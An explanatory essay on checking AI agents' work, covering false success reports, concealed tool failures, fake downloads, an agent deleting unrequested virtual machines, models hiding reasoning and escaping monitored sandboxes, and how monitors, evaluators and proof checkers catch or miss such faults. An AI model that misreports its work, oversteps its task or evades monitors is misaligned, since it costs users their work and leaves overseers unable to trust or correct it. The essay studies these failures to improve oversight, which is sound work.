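People who hand a task to an AI agent usually rely on the agent to report what it did, much as Cruise's regulators had to rely on the company for an account of what its car had done. The agent works for minutes or hours and then ends with a message such as "All files reviewed and corrected". Agents often end failed runs with the same kind of message, so a careful user has to check the work another way, which can use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

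### Where the closing message comes from

An agent consists of an AI model, which produces text, and an ordinary program around it, called a harness, which lets the model act. Suppose a user asks an agent to correct a date in a contract:

1. The harness gives the model the request and a list of tools, such as one for reading files and one for changing them.
2. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and the file to use it on.
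3. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text. This may be the contents of the contract or an error message.
4. The model processes everything so far and writes the next call, for example one that replaces the date.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message instead of another call. The harness then stops and shows the user that message.

The model generates the closing message the same way it generates the rest of its text. It can draw on the tool results, so the message is often right. But step 5 does not include opening the contract to check which date it now contains. If the replacement failed without an error and the model did not read the file again, the message will probably describe what should have happened.

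The harness also keeps a log of every call and result. The log is better evidence than the model's message because the harness, not the model, writes it as the calls happen. But it only records what the tools returned, and it can run to hundreds of entries.

### Four ways for a report to be false

An agent can make an honest mistake in its report by misreading the result. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), agents in a simulated house had to report whether a microwave was open or closed. The microwave was closed and in full view. Two models reported that it was closed, but a third saw the same image and reported that it was open.

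Agents sometimes report that a task is complete without checking the result. *RUIBench* (2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on controlling robots. Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed runs, and Codex did so in 70.9%. The agents made most of these false claims (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex) without looking at the scene again. Yet the last images they had received were usually enough to reveal the failure. A fresh AI model that saw only those images recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's claims and 80.9% of Codex's as false.

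An agent may also check its work with a test too weak to detect errors. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs, of which 35 ended with a final report. In all 35 reports, the agent stated that it had verified every requirement. The agents could not see the real test, so they had to invent their own. In one task, two versions of an agent both reached zero errors on their own check, but one repaired the work while the other changed what the check compared.

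A failure is concealed when the run contains clear evidence that something went wrong and the agent's report leaves it out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new family of models, gives an example from the company's own research. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, edited a draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when, according to OpenAI's monitoring system, it knew it had not. A script had filled in the expected answer.

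These failures leave different traces and need different repairs:

| Failure | What the log shows | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The agent looked at the result and misread it | A second reading by other means |
| Check never run | No look at the result after the last change | A rule that the agent must look before it finishes |
| Check too weak to fail | A check that passed | A test that the agent did not write |
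| Concealed failure | An error, followed by a claim of success | A comparison of the message with the log |

Real cases can be hard to classify. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) retells one that the computer scientist Stuart Russell described to *Fortune*. A user gave Claude Code 80 files to examine and fix. It said all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. The report was false, but these facts don't show why. The model may have lost track of the list, or it may have made up results for files it had not opened.

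### When the task is impossible

Guo, Liu and colleagues tested what AI agents report when something stops them from completing a task (*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, ICML 2026). They call concealing a failure "upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide bad news from their managers.

They gave 11 models 200 tasks, each with an ordinary obstacle. Nothing in the requests encouraged the agents to lie. The researchers had one of the 11, GPT-5, read every final answer, including its own, and judge whether the answer disclosed the problem. The table shows how often the answers did not:

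| Obstacle | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the attached file was broken | 62.5% | 27.5%, 97.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | 76.4% | 55%, 90% |
| The file was unreadable, and the agent used a similarly named one | 53.6% | 2.5%, 90% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading a file | 72.1% | 30%, 97.5% |
| The file to download did not exist | 60.7% | 0%, 82.5% |

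When the file did not exist, the agents wrote a fake and passed it off as the download in an average of 45% of trials. Guo and colleagues did not count fakes that contained any hint that they were synthetic.

Their formal definition uses a score Φ, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. With *g* as the goal, *R* as the final report and τ as the full record of the run, upward deception occurs when

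Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(τ, *g*)

The agent reports a success where the record shows a failure. This definition alone would also include the misread microwave. The experiments are more selective, because the broken tool sent the model an error message. In one log, a search for a drug's dose returned nothing, and the agent then gave a specific dose. The second obstacle is weaker evidence of concealment, since a model might answer from general knowledge without detecting that the file was no help.

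Fairly small changes to the task had large effects. Many requests required an answer in a fixed format, such as one of several options. When the researchers removed this requirement, the rate of unreported failure in three of the worst models fell by 22 to 40 percentage points. Instructions not to guess and to report any problem lowered concealment by 33 to 48 points, but concealment still occurred in 25% to 50% of trials. In a later test, the researchers added a tool used only to report failures. Concealment fell from 92.5% to 25% when the reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing.

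Every task had an obstacle, so these figures don't show how often agents give false reports in ordinary work. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. There is strong evidence that concealment was common among models of that generation and occurred without unusual pressure.

### When nothing blocks the task

Agents also give false reports on tasks they could have completed. One developer had two models attempt four simple web browser tasks, 20 times each, and then checked the page against a condition the agents had not seen. Neither model reported a failure in these 160 undisturbed runs, but 91 runs ended in a false claim of success. Both models logged in to a website correctly every time. On a task that required a set number of items on a page, they failed in 38 of 40 runs and reported success in all 38.

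When the developer cut off the login session halfway through, one of the models reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. It may not have reported other failures because it didn't detect them. This was a small experiment by one person, and results varied widely between tasks, so 91 in 160 is a poor estimate of how often agents fail elsewhere. But in the undisturbed runs, the closing message did not help distinguish successes from failures.

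*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) examines the finished work instead of the model's message about it. The researchers gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography, and asked for edits that could be reversed. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by expense type, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing correct answers themselves.

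After 20 edits, the three best models had on average lost or corrupted about 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was 50%. A loss of 25% over 20 edits is about 1.4% per edit, but about 80% of the damage came from a few pairs of edits that each lowered the score by at least 10 points. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly introduced errors into it, which are harder to notice because the document looks complete.

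Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Four of the models scored about 6 points lower on average when given tools to read and write files and run programs. Newer models are probably better, since the share of content that OpenAI's models preserved had risen from 15% to 72% in 16 months. Still, seeing an agent handle code well gives a user little reason to assume that it will handle a ledger equally well.

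### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI has acknowledged since 2025 that its coding agents sometimes claim to have done work they have not done. Nolan reports that the company said Codex would falsely claim to have completed "extremely difficult or impossible software engineering tasks", including changing code that did not exist.

For the July 2026 report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI reran past ChatGPT conversations with the new model and predicted that it would make about 30% fewer false claims of finished work than GPT-5.5. In the company's own coding work, however, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that users would strongly object to. It also cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. OpenAI called the absolute rates low but advised people to supervise the model's coding, particularly on long tasks.

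Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the new model, Astra, misrepresented its work a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports. When a task needed a web search and the search tool was unavailable, Astra failed to admit this a tenth as often as Sol. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products, so the results are useful for comparing the models but not for predicting how often a customer will get a false report.

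OpenAI also simulated both models on 54,218 of its own past coding tasks. A monitor flagged minor or moderate misbehaviour in 13.6% of tasks for Astra, down from 19.5% for Sol. These flags cover overstated success and several other faults. Part of the decline may come from poorer detection, because the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there.

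### Whether training is the cause

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, with a grader's score as the reward. A common explanation for false reports is that training rewards what the grader can see. If the grader judges answers by how complete they look, a confident false report will score higher than an admission of failure. The report has no effect on the score if the grader looks only at the final state of the files, so training does not push the agent to report accurately.

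*EnvOpt* (2026) gives a clear example of the second problem. In two attempts at the same task, an agent tried to deliver some audio clips without permission, and the tool rejected the delivery. The agent admitted this in one attempt but claimed in the other that it had delivered the clips. In both attempts, it later obtained permission and delivered the clips properly. The grader checked only the final delivery and gave both attempts full reward.

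This example shows only that the training did not penalise a false report. The training would have taught the model to make one only if a false report scored better than a true one. The Amazon scientist Aditya Singhal told Nolan that human graders had favoured longer answers because they looked more thorough, so models learned to write at length. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that training a model to give helpful, complete-looking answers leads it to give them even when its tools have failed.

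The effect of the fixed answer format fits this explanation, because a format with no place for "I could not open the file" encourages answers that look complete. Astra's improvement also fits, since OpenAI had changed how it graded the model in training. But OpenAI had also changed the training data, so the improvement can't be credited to grading alone. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained specifically against deception, never concealed that a file it was meant to download did not exist, but it concealed a broken reading tool in 62.5% of trials. Training can evidently reduce false reports, but the improvement may not carry over to a slightly different obstacle.

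Other evidence suggests that training is only part of the cause. Adding the tool for reporting failures greatly reduced concealment in some tasks without any retraining. Guo and colleagues think agents may treat an error message as a minor glitch because it arrives as one more line of text. Making errors more prominent does not fully solve the problem. When *RUIBench* reported failed actions to the agent, the share of failed runs that ended in a claim of completion fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. OpenAI suspects that greater persistence explains part of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour. An agent can also misread a picture of a microwave without any incentive to do so.

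A more direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, with graders that differ only in whether they penalise false reports. If the explanation is right, the penalised copy should make fewer false claims, including on tasks unlike those in its training.

### Checking the result with a separate program

A user can avoid relying on the agent's message by having another program read the result. Suppose the treasurer of a club has a ledger of 400 payments. Three March payments to Lakeside Print are listed under "Office" but were really for an event. The treasurer asks an agent to move them to "Events". The check then works as follows:

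1. Before the agent starts, the treasurer declares the expected effects. Payments 118, 131 and 140 should change category, and nothing else in the ledger should change.
2. The checking program saves a copy of the ledger where the agent cannot alter it.
3. The agent does its work and ends with the message "All three payments moved to Events".
4. The checking program opens the real ledger. It splits each line into number, date, payee, amount and category, so that a harmless change of spacing does not count as a difference.
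5. It compares every payment with the saved copy and with the declared effects.
6. It returns "pass", "fail" or "no verdict", for example if it cannot read the file. This result replaces the agent's message as the status of the task.

Suppose the agent has confused two payments of $85:

| Item | Before | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office total | $1,900 | $1,455 | $1,455 |
| Events total | $3,100 | $3,545 | $3,545 |
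| 118, Lakeside Print, $120 | Office | Events | Events |
| 131, Lakeside Print, $85 | Office | Events | **Office** |
| 133, Lakeside Parking, $85 | Office | Office | **Events** |
| 140, Lakeside Print, $240 | Office | Events | Events |
| The other 396 payments | | No change | No change |

The program reports a failure and lists payments 131 and 133. The treasurer sees "not done", whatever the agent wrote. A check of the totals alone would have passed, because the two mistakes cancel out. An agent that had written its own test might well have checked only the totals.

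Writing the check before the work begins prevents anyone from fitting it to the result. *Veritas* (2026) automates this step by generating a checking program from the task and its starting files before any attempt is made. *StateAct* (2026) adds a way to act on a failure by letting its checker send the agent back to fix a specific fault up to three times. The checker receives the task and the saved files but never the agent's account of its work. It also rejects evidence that appears only in a side file the agent created, since an agent could otherwise pass by correcting a copy of a ledger and leaving the original unchanged.

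### What the check misses

The program reads only the ledger, so the check would still pass if the agent also emailed Lakeside Print or made the ledger public. The treasurer could add "no messages sent" to the expected effects, but nobody can list everything that should stay the same on a computer connected to the internet. Limiting what the agent can do is more practical, for example by not giving it access to email.

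Checking each action catches some side effects that a comparison of files misses. *Gaia2* (2026) compares every change an agent makes with the shortest sequence of changes that would complete the task. This would reveal a message sent through the wrong app, or a payment deleted and then restored, but somebody has to work out the sequence in advance.

A goal can also be wrong. If the treasurer had misremembered and the printing was for the office, the program would confirm that the agent had followed its instructions, even though three payments were in the wrong place. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a similar error in which the page on the screen looks right but the agent has changed the wrong account.

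Another of OpenAI's examples from GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a plausible check can miss such an error. A user asked the model to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers on a remote server. The model could not find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their running programs and deleted working copies of code. A check that the three requested machines were absent from that place would have passed, because they had never been there. To detect the damage, the check also needed to confirm that all the other machines were intact.

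Quality is the hardest thing to check. If the treasurer had asked for a letter explaining the change to members, a program could confirm that the letter exists, has the right length and mentions $445, but not that it is clear or tactful. Even factual content can take a lot of work to check automatically. Laban and colleagues had to write a separate program for each of their 52 fields, so that changing 200 grams of butter to 800 would count as serious damage and changing it to 0.2 kilograms would count as none.

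### Approving actions one by one

People can approve each action before the agent takes it instead of checking the result. Claude Code originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To test whether users would catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 people through a research company to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about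 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and risked nothing, which may have made them less careful than real users, but they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic filter that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the result is much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate is. If people at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

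Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off the program's requests for approval or told it not to ask again about commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

People are much more critical when Claude Code presents a plan, rejecting 39% of plans. Part of the difference must be that a plan contains more to disagree with. But a plan is also easier to compare with what the user wanted, while a single command may make sense only to someone who has followed the previous twenty. Asking for approval less often, when the user has a real choice to make, would probably get more careful answers.

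Experienced users seem to move from approving actions to stepping in when something looks wrong. According to Blockchain News, an Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after 750 uses. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, an increase The Decoder describes as small. The increase may reflect closer attention, but it could also be a side effect of switching approvals off, because a user who no longer gets a request to reject has to interrupt the agent to stop it.

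### Whether checking costs more than it saves

Delegating work to an AI agent may save no time if every report needs checking. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit post in which a user complained that an agent strayed from its instructions so often that supervising it took "several times longer than just doing it myself".

Mittal and colleagues used an AI model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for failures of this kind and found 6,623 instances. In 10.3% of these, the agent had reported actions it never took. These figures do not show how common the failures are, since people tend to post about bad experiences. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, who expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Checking only when something looks wrong is therefore risky. However, the study relied on opinions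 and complaints, and did not measure how long checking took.

A simple formula shows when delegation pays. It saves a person time if

*s* + *v* + *p* × *r* < *d*

where *s* is the time to explain the task, *v* the time to check the result, *p* the chance that the agent fails, *r* the time to repair a failure and *d* the time to do the task by hand. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, five minutes to explain and, after a failure, an hour to redo. If the agent fails 20% of the time and checking takes 10 minutes, the total is 5 + 10 + 12 = 27 minutes, and delegation saves more than half an hour. If checking takes 45 minutes, the total is 62 minutes, and the person would have done better without the agent.

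Checking a result is more worthwhile when it is much easier than producing the result. Running a finished program on known examples takes far less time than writing the program. Checking a summary of a long report may require reading the whole report, which is most of the work of summarising it. In the treasurer's case, the check takes a fraction of a second, but declaring the change's expected effects requires finding the three payments, which the treasurer could then move in a minute. The check would be more worthwhile for a change that affects hundreds of payments but that a short rule can describe.

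People can also check a sample. In Russell's example, the agent had opened 11 of 80 files. If the user had picked two files at random and looked for them in the log, the chance that the agent had opened both was

11/80 × 10/79 ≈ 1.7%

Checking two files would therefore have exposed the false report about 98% of the time. The user has to choose the files, because an agent choosing its own examples could pick two of the 11.

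Sampling is much worse at finding rare faults. If the agent had mishandled only one of the 80 files, a random sample of eight would have had a one in ten chance of including it. Sampling would have had the same problem with Laban and colleagues' documents, because a few bad edits caused most of the damage. With the best model, 6.5% of the 20-edit sequences had a serious failure in the first two edits, and 38% had one by the end. A user who checked the first two edits and then trusted the rest would have missed most of these failures. When one wrong entry can do great harm, as in a bank's ledger or a patient's records, using a program to compare every entry is safer than having a person read a few.

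Better evidence would make human checks faster. Mittal and colleagues note that raw logs are tedious to read, and suggest that the system supply screenshots or short replays of the agent's actions. Programmers already have something similar in a diff, a list of every changed line, which ordinary software produces by comparing the files before and after. After an agent went beyond its task, one participant in their survey started reading the diff every time before accepting changes, instead of relying on the agent's report. A diff would quickly reveal a payment in the wrong category. It would be less useful to the owner of the 80 files, because a file the agent never opened looks the same in a diff as one it read and found correct.

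## Checks carried out by other machines

AI agents now produce far more work than people can read, so other programs do much of the checking. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' computers during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for similar cases in about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did). A person reading one transcript a minute would need about 4,000 working years to read them all. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, cut the number to 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. Reading them at the same rate would still have taken a person 77 working years.

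A monitor like this can examine almost any kind of work, but its mistakes are hard to predict. A proof checker, which tests whether each step of a mathematical argument follows from the steps before it, very rarely accepts a wrong argument, but it can check only claims that somebody has stated exactly.

### What an AI monitor sees

Developers typically use one advanced AI model to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests new models before their release. The monitor examines the other model's actions and the reasoning text in which that model plans what to do next.

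The harness records the agent's actions, but the reasoning text is the model's own account. This account can help explain an action, for example by showing whether the agent deleted a file by mistake or to hide an error, but it may leave out things that influenced the model.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of automatic monitoring, followed by a human response. The first layer is a set of activation probes, small programs that look for telltale patterns in a model's internal calculations. The others are an AI reviewer, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. It makes sense to start with probes because they take little computing power, while an investigation can take as long as the work it examines. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

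Filtering in stages reduces the amount of reading but misses some real cases. In Anthropic's search, Claude saw only the transcripts that a simple scan had flagged. If each of two stages misses 10% of the real cases that reach it, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% get through both. To miss fewer cases, two checkers have to examine the same work, and a flag from either one has to be enough.

A monitor also can't flag work it never receives. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because it had left out a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this set only while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

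The wider search found all four incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the search was thorough. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have found all four one time in 16. The four were also alike, since they all came from tests built by the same outside company.

### Models that are harder to monitor

AISI uses the word "monitorability" for how well monitors can catch a particular AI system when it misbehaves. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on AISI's tests, find that many of the properties behind it are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives several of the results:

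- GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads reasoning text would see none of this work.
- Newer models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to. They still found this difficult when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The tests did not measure how often models do this without an instruction.
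- Researchers asked models to get out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an agent would escape in ordinary use, but the rise since earlier models is still worrying. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

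Testing is becoming less reliable too. In 96% of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that its behaviour might be under evaluation. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in actual use.

Developers could make monitoring less effective if they penalise a model whenever a monitor finds incriminating reasoning. The model might learn to misbehave less, or it might learn to leave out the incriminating reasoning. OpenAI says it wants to monitor agents without giving them a reason to hide what they are doing.

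### Checkers that share their mistakes

Adding a second monitor seems an obvious improvement. If each monitor misses 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, both will miss a fault only 1% of the time. But two monitors built in similar ways will probably miss many of the same faults. If *p* is the share that each one misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

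With *p* at 10%, the result depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Out of 1,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 (always the same faults) | 10% | 100 |

If two monitors each miss 10% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second misses 55% of the faults that the first misses, so together they miss 5.5%. Pairing the first monitor with an independent checker that misses half of all faults would be slightly better, since together they would miss 5%. It can therefore be worth pairing a good monitor with a much cruder check, provided the crude check fails for different reasons.

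More copies of the same monitor may add almost nothing. Two copies' misses would have a correlation of 0.5 if, for example, 5.3% of faults were invisible to this type of monitor and each copy missed a random 5% of the rest. A third copy would then lower the share of faults that every copy misses from 5.5% to about 5.3%, and further copies could not lower it below the 5.3% that are invisible to them all.

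There is some evidence that AI reviewers are biased towards their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. A reviewer with the same preferences as the author would probably approve many of the author's mistakes. But Hong studied research quality, and a model that overrates its own research might still notice when a copy of itself deletes the wrong files. In *RUIBench*, a fresh model detected most of the cases in which robot-controlling agents falsely reported completing a task.

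Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from Claude models. Claude may well find a weak argument or an error in a calculation, but its approval is much less useful as evidence that people can trust Claude, because a model with hidden bad intentions would have a reason to approve.

Developers can reduce the overlap by using a monitor from another company or by giving the second monitor different evidence. For example, one monitor could read the agent's actions while an ordinary program compared the files from before and after the agent's work. The agent's persuasive description of a harmful change might mislead the monitor but would not affect the comparison.

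### What outside evaluators can see

Monitors also need to be tested, and the company that built them may miss the same problems they do. Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks examining OpenAI's monitoring and found gaps in it, which they report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. One was a METR employee and the other was from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI gave them access to its internal code, the monitor's instructions and settings, and internal documents, and about a dozen of its staff answered their technical questions.

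They needed this access partly to estimate how much of the agents' work the system covered. If a monitor catches 95% of the faults in the work it receives but receives only 60% of the work, it catches 57% of all faults. A company that published only the 95% figure would mislead readers.

Other evaluators have seen much less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they would have had little chance of finding anything Anthropic had overlooked. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither.

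They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They had less confidence in the company's safeguards and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

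Anthropic announced better terms in October 2026. It gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and dropped its veto over their reports, though it can still require narrow redactions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether the review's findings depended significantly on the redacted material, so that readers could allow for missing evidence. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

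In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably bar METR from checking Anthropic.

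METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition, found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This evidence was useful because it did not come from Anthropic's tests.

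Gyges makes a stronger case about authority. METR can warn the public, but it can't order Anthropic to stop training a model, and its access depends on Anthropic's consent. Its reviews provide useful information, but they can restrain Anthropic only if someone with more power acts on them.

### How a proof checker works

A proof checker can remove the need to trust a proof's author. The author writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, in which every step must follow from a fixed set of rules. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. Lean, the best-known proof checker among mathematicians, works this way.

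A famous false proof that 2 = 1 shows what the kernel does. It starts with two equal numbers, *a* = *b*, neither of them zero:

1. Multiply both sides by *a*: a² = ab
2. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b²
3. Factorise: (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)
4. Divide both sides by (a − b): a + b = b
5. Replace *a* with *b* and divide by *b*: 2 = 1

The kernel would accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. The rule for division requires a proof that the divisor is not zero, and *a* − *b* is zero because the numbers are equal. The author's reputation and the confidence of the explanation make no difference. An AI model can make thousands of bad attempts without harm, because the kernel rejects them.

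Machine checking makes it possible to rely on proofs that nobody has read. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that Claude took 11 days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Reading all 13 million lines at one a second would take almost two working years. But a mathematician who wants to know what Claude proved needs to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2.

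### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Proof checkers can also establish facts about software, but people have rarely used them for this because it takes so much labour. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse).

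The project used Rocq, a proof checker that also relies on a small kernel, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). It began with fuzz tests, which feed a library large amounts of random data to see whether it crashes. For each test, the work went roughly as follows:

1. Software turned the fuzz test into a mathematical statement that the test program would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes.
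2. Claude tried to prove the statement for the compiled program, the instructions that a processor actually runs.
3. If the library had a bug that made the statement false, no proof was possible, and Claude wrote a correction.
4. Rocq checked the finished proof.

Claude found and corrected hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in the widely used library libexpat, which certain inputs could cause to write past the end of the memory set aside for them. The number of possible 64-megabyte inputs has more than 150 million digits, so random tests can try only a tiny fraction of them, while a proof covers them all.

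The proofs came to about 180 million lines. A typical program had 18,000 instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Basing the proofs on the compiled program made them longer but removed the need to trust the compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into instructions.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the proofs. They cover 239 test programs, so they do not apply to parts of a library that those programs never use. They also assume a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and of a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and phones use other processors, on which the same library runs as different instructions. A mistake in the programmer's code would usually show up on both types of processor, so the proofs are strong evidence, but not proof, that the laptop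 version is safe too.

### Proving the right statement

A program that never crashes may still do the wrong thing. An image library that returned a black square for every photograph could still be proved never to crash. Claude also proved that zlib, the Linux kernel's code for compressing data, follows RFC 1950, a published description of the format. This proof is stronger because it covers what the code does as well as whether it crashes.

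The statement being proved can also contain a mistake that is easy to overlook. Suppose a club's treasurer wants proof that a payment program never lets the club's balance fall below zero. The programmer represents the balance in Lean as a natural number, which can't be negative. Lean defines subtraction of natural numbers so that any result that would fall below zero becomes zero, so 30 − 50 is 0. The statement "the balance is never negative" is then true of any program, including one that pays out $50 from an account holding $30. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, even though the program could overdraw the club's real account.

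No proof checker can detect this kind of mistake, because it has no access to what the treasurer wanted. A person has to read the statement and its definitions and compare them with the purpose. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it can still be hard. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one sentence, while the statements about the libraries depend on models of a processor and an operating system.

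A useful way to test the statement is to try to prove it for a program with a deliberate fault. If the treasurer's programmer removed the check for sufficient funds and Lean still accepted a proof, the statement would be too weak. It also helps if somebody other than the agent chooses the statement, because an agent that writes both the statement and the proof can choose something easy to prove, much as agents often pass tests they wrote themselves.

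### Who checks the checker

If a monitor checks an agent, something has to check the monitor, and something else has to check that checker. Adding machines doesn't end this regress, since each new one might also be wrong. The usual reply is that the chain can end in a checker that is small, open to inspection and thoroughly tested.

The kernel of Lean, the part that checks proofs, is only several thousand lines long, and anyone can read it. Programmers have also written independent versions in other languages. A false theorem could get past two of them only if both had errors that let it through.

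Kernels can contain errors, and Rocq's developers keep a public list of past ones that could have let Rocq accept a false statement. An honest author is unlikely to run into such an error by accident. An AI model trained to get proofs accepted is riskier, because it might try so many approaches that it finds such an error. That is a good reason to run important proofs through a second kernel, which takes little more than computer time.

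An AI monitor is itself a huge model, and nobody can tell from reading its code which faults it will miss, so developers have to test how it behaves. OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current work and attempts by testers to defeat the system. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

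Such tests can measure a monitor's reliability only roughly. If it catches all of 100 planted faults, it could still miss about 3% of faults of the same kind, and possibly many more of a kind that nobody thought to plant. People can also read a random sample of the work the monitor did not flag. If they read 3,000 transcripts (50 hours at a minute each) and found no serious fault, the rate in the rest would probably be below one in 1,000. Among 481 million transcripts, that could still leave up to 481,000 serious faults.

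For particular dangers, developers can use something simpler than a monitor, such as a short program that blocks an agent's connection to the internet without having to judge the agent's intentions. Such a program does the same job as the hardware interlocks that the Therac-25's makers left out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists blocking measures like this, including sandboxes, alongside monitoring that reviews actions afterwards.

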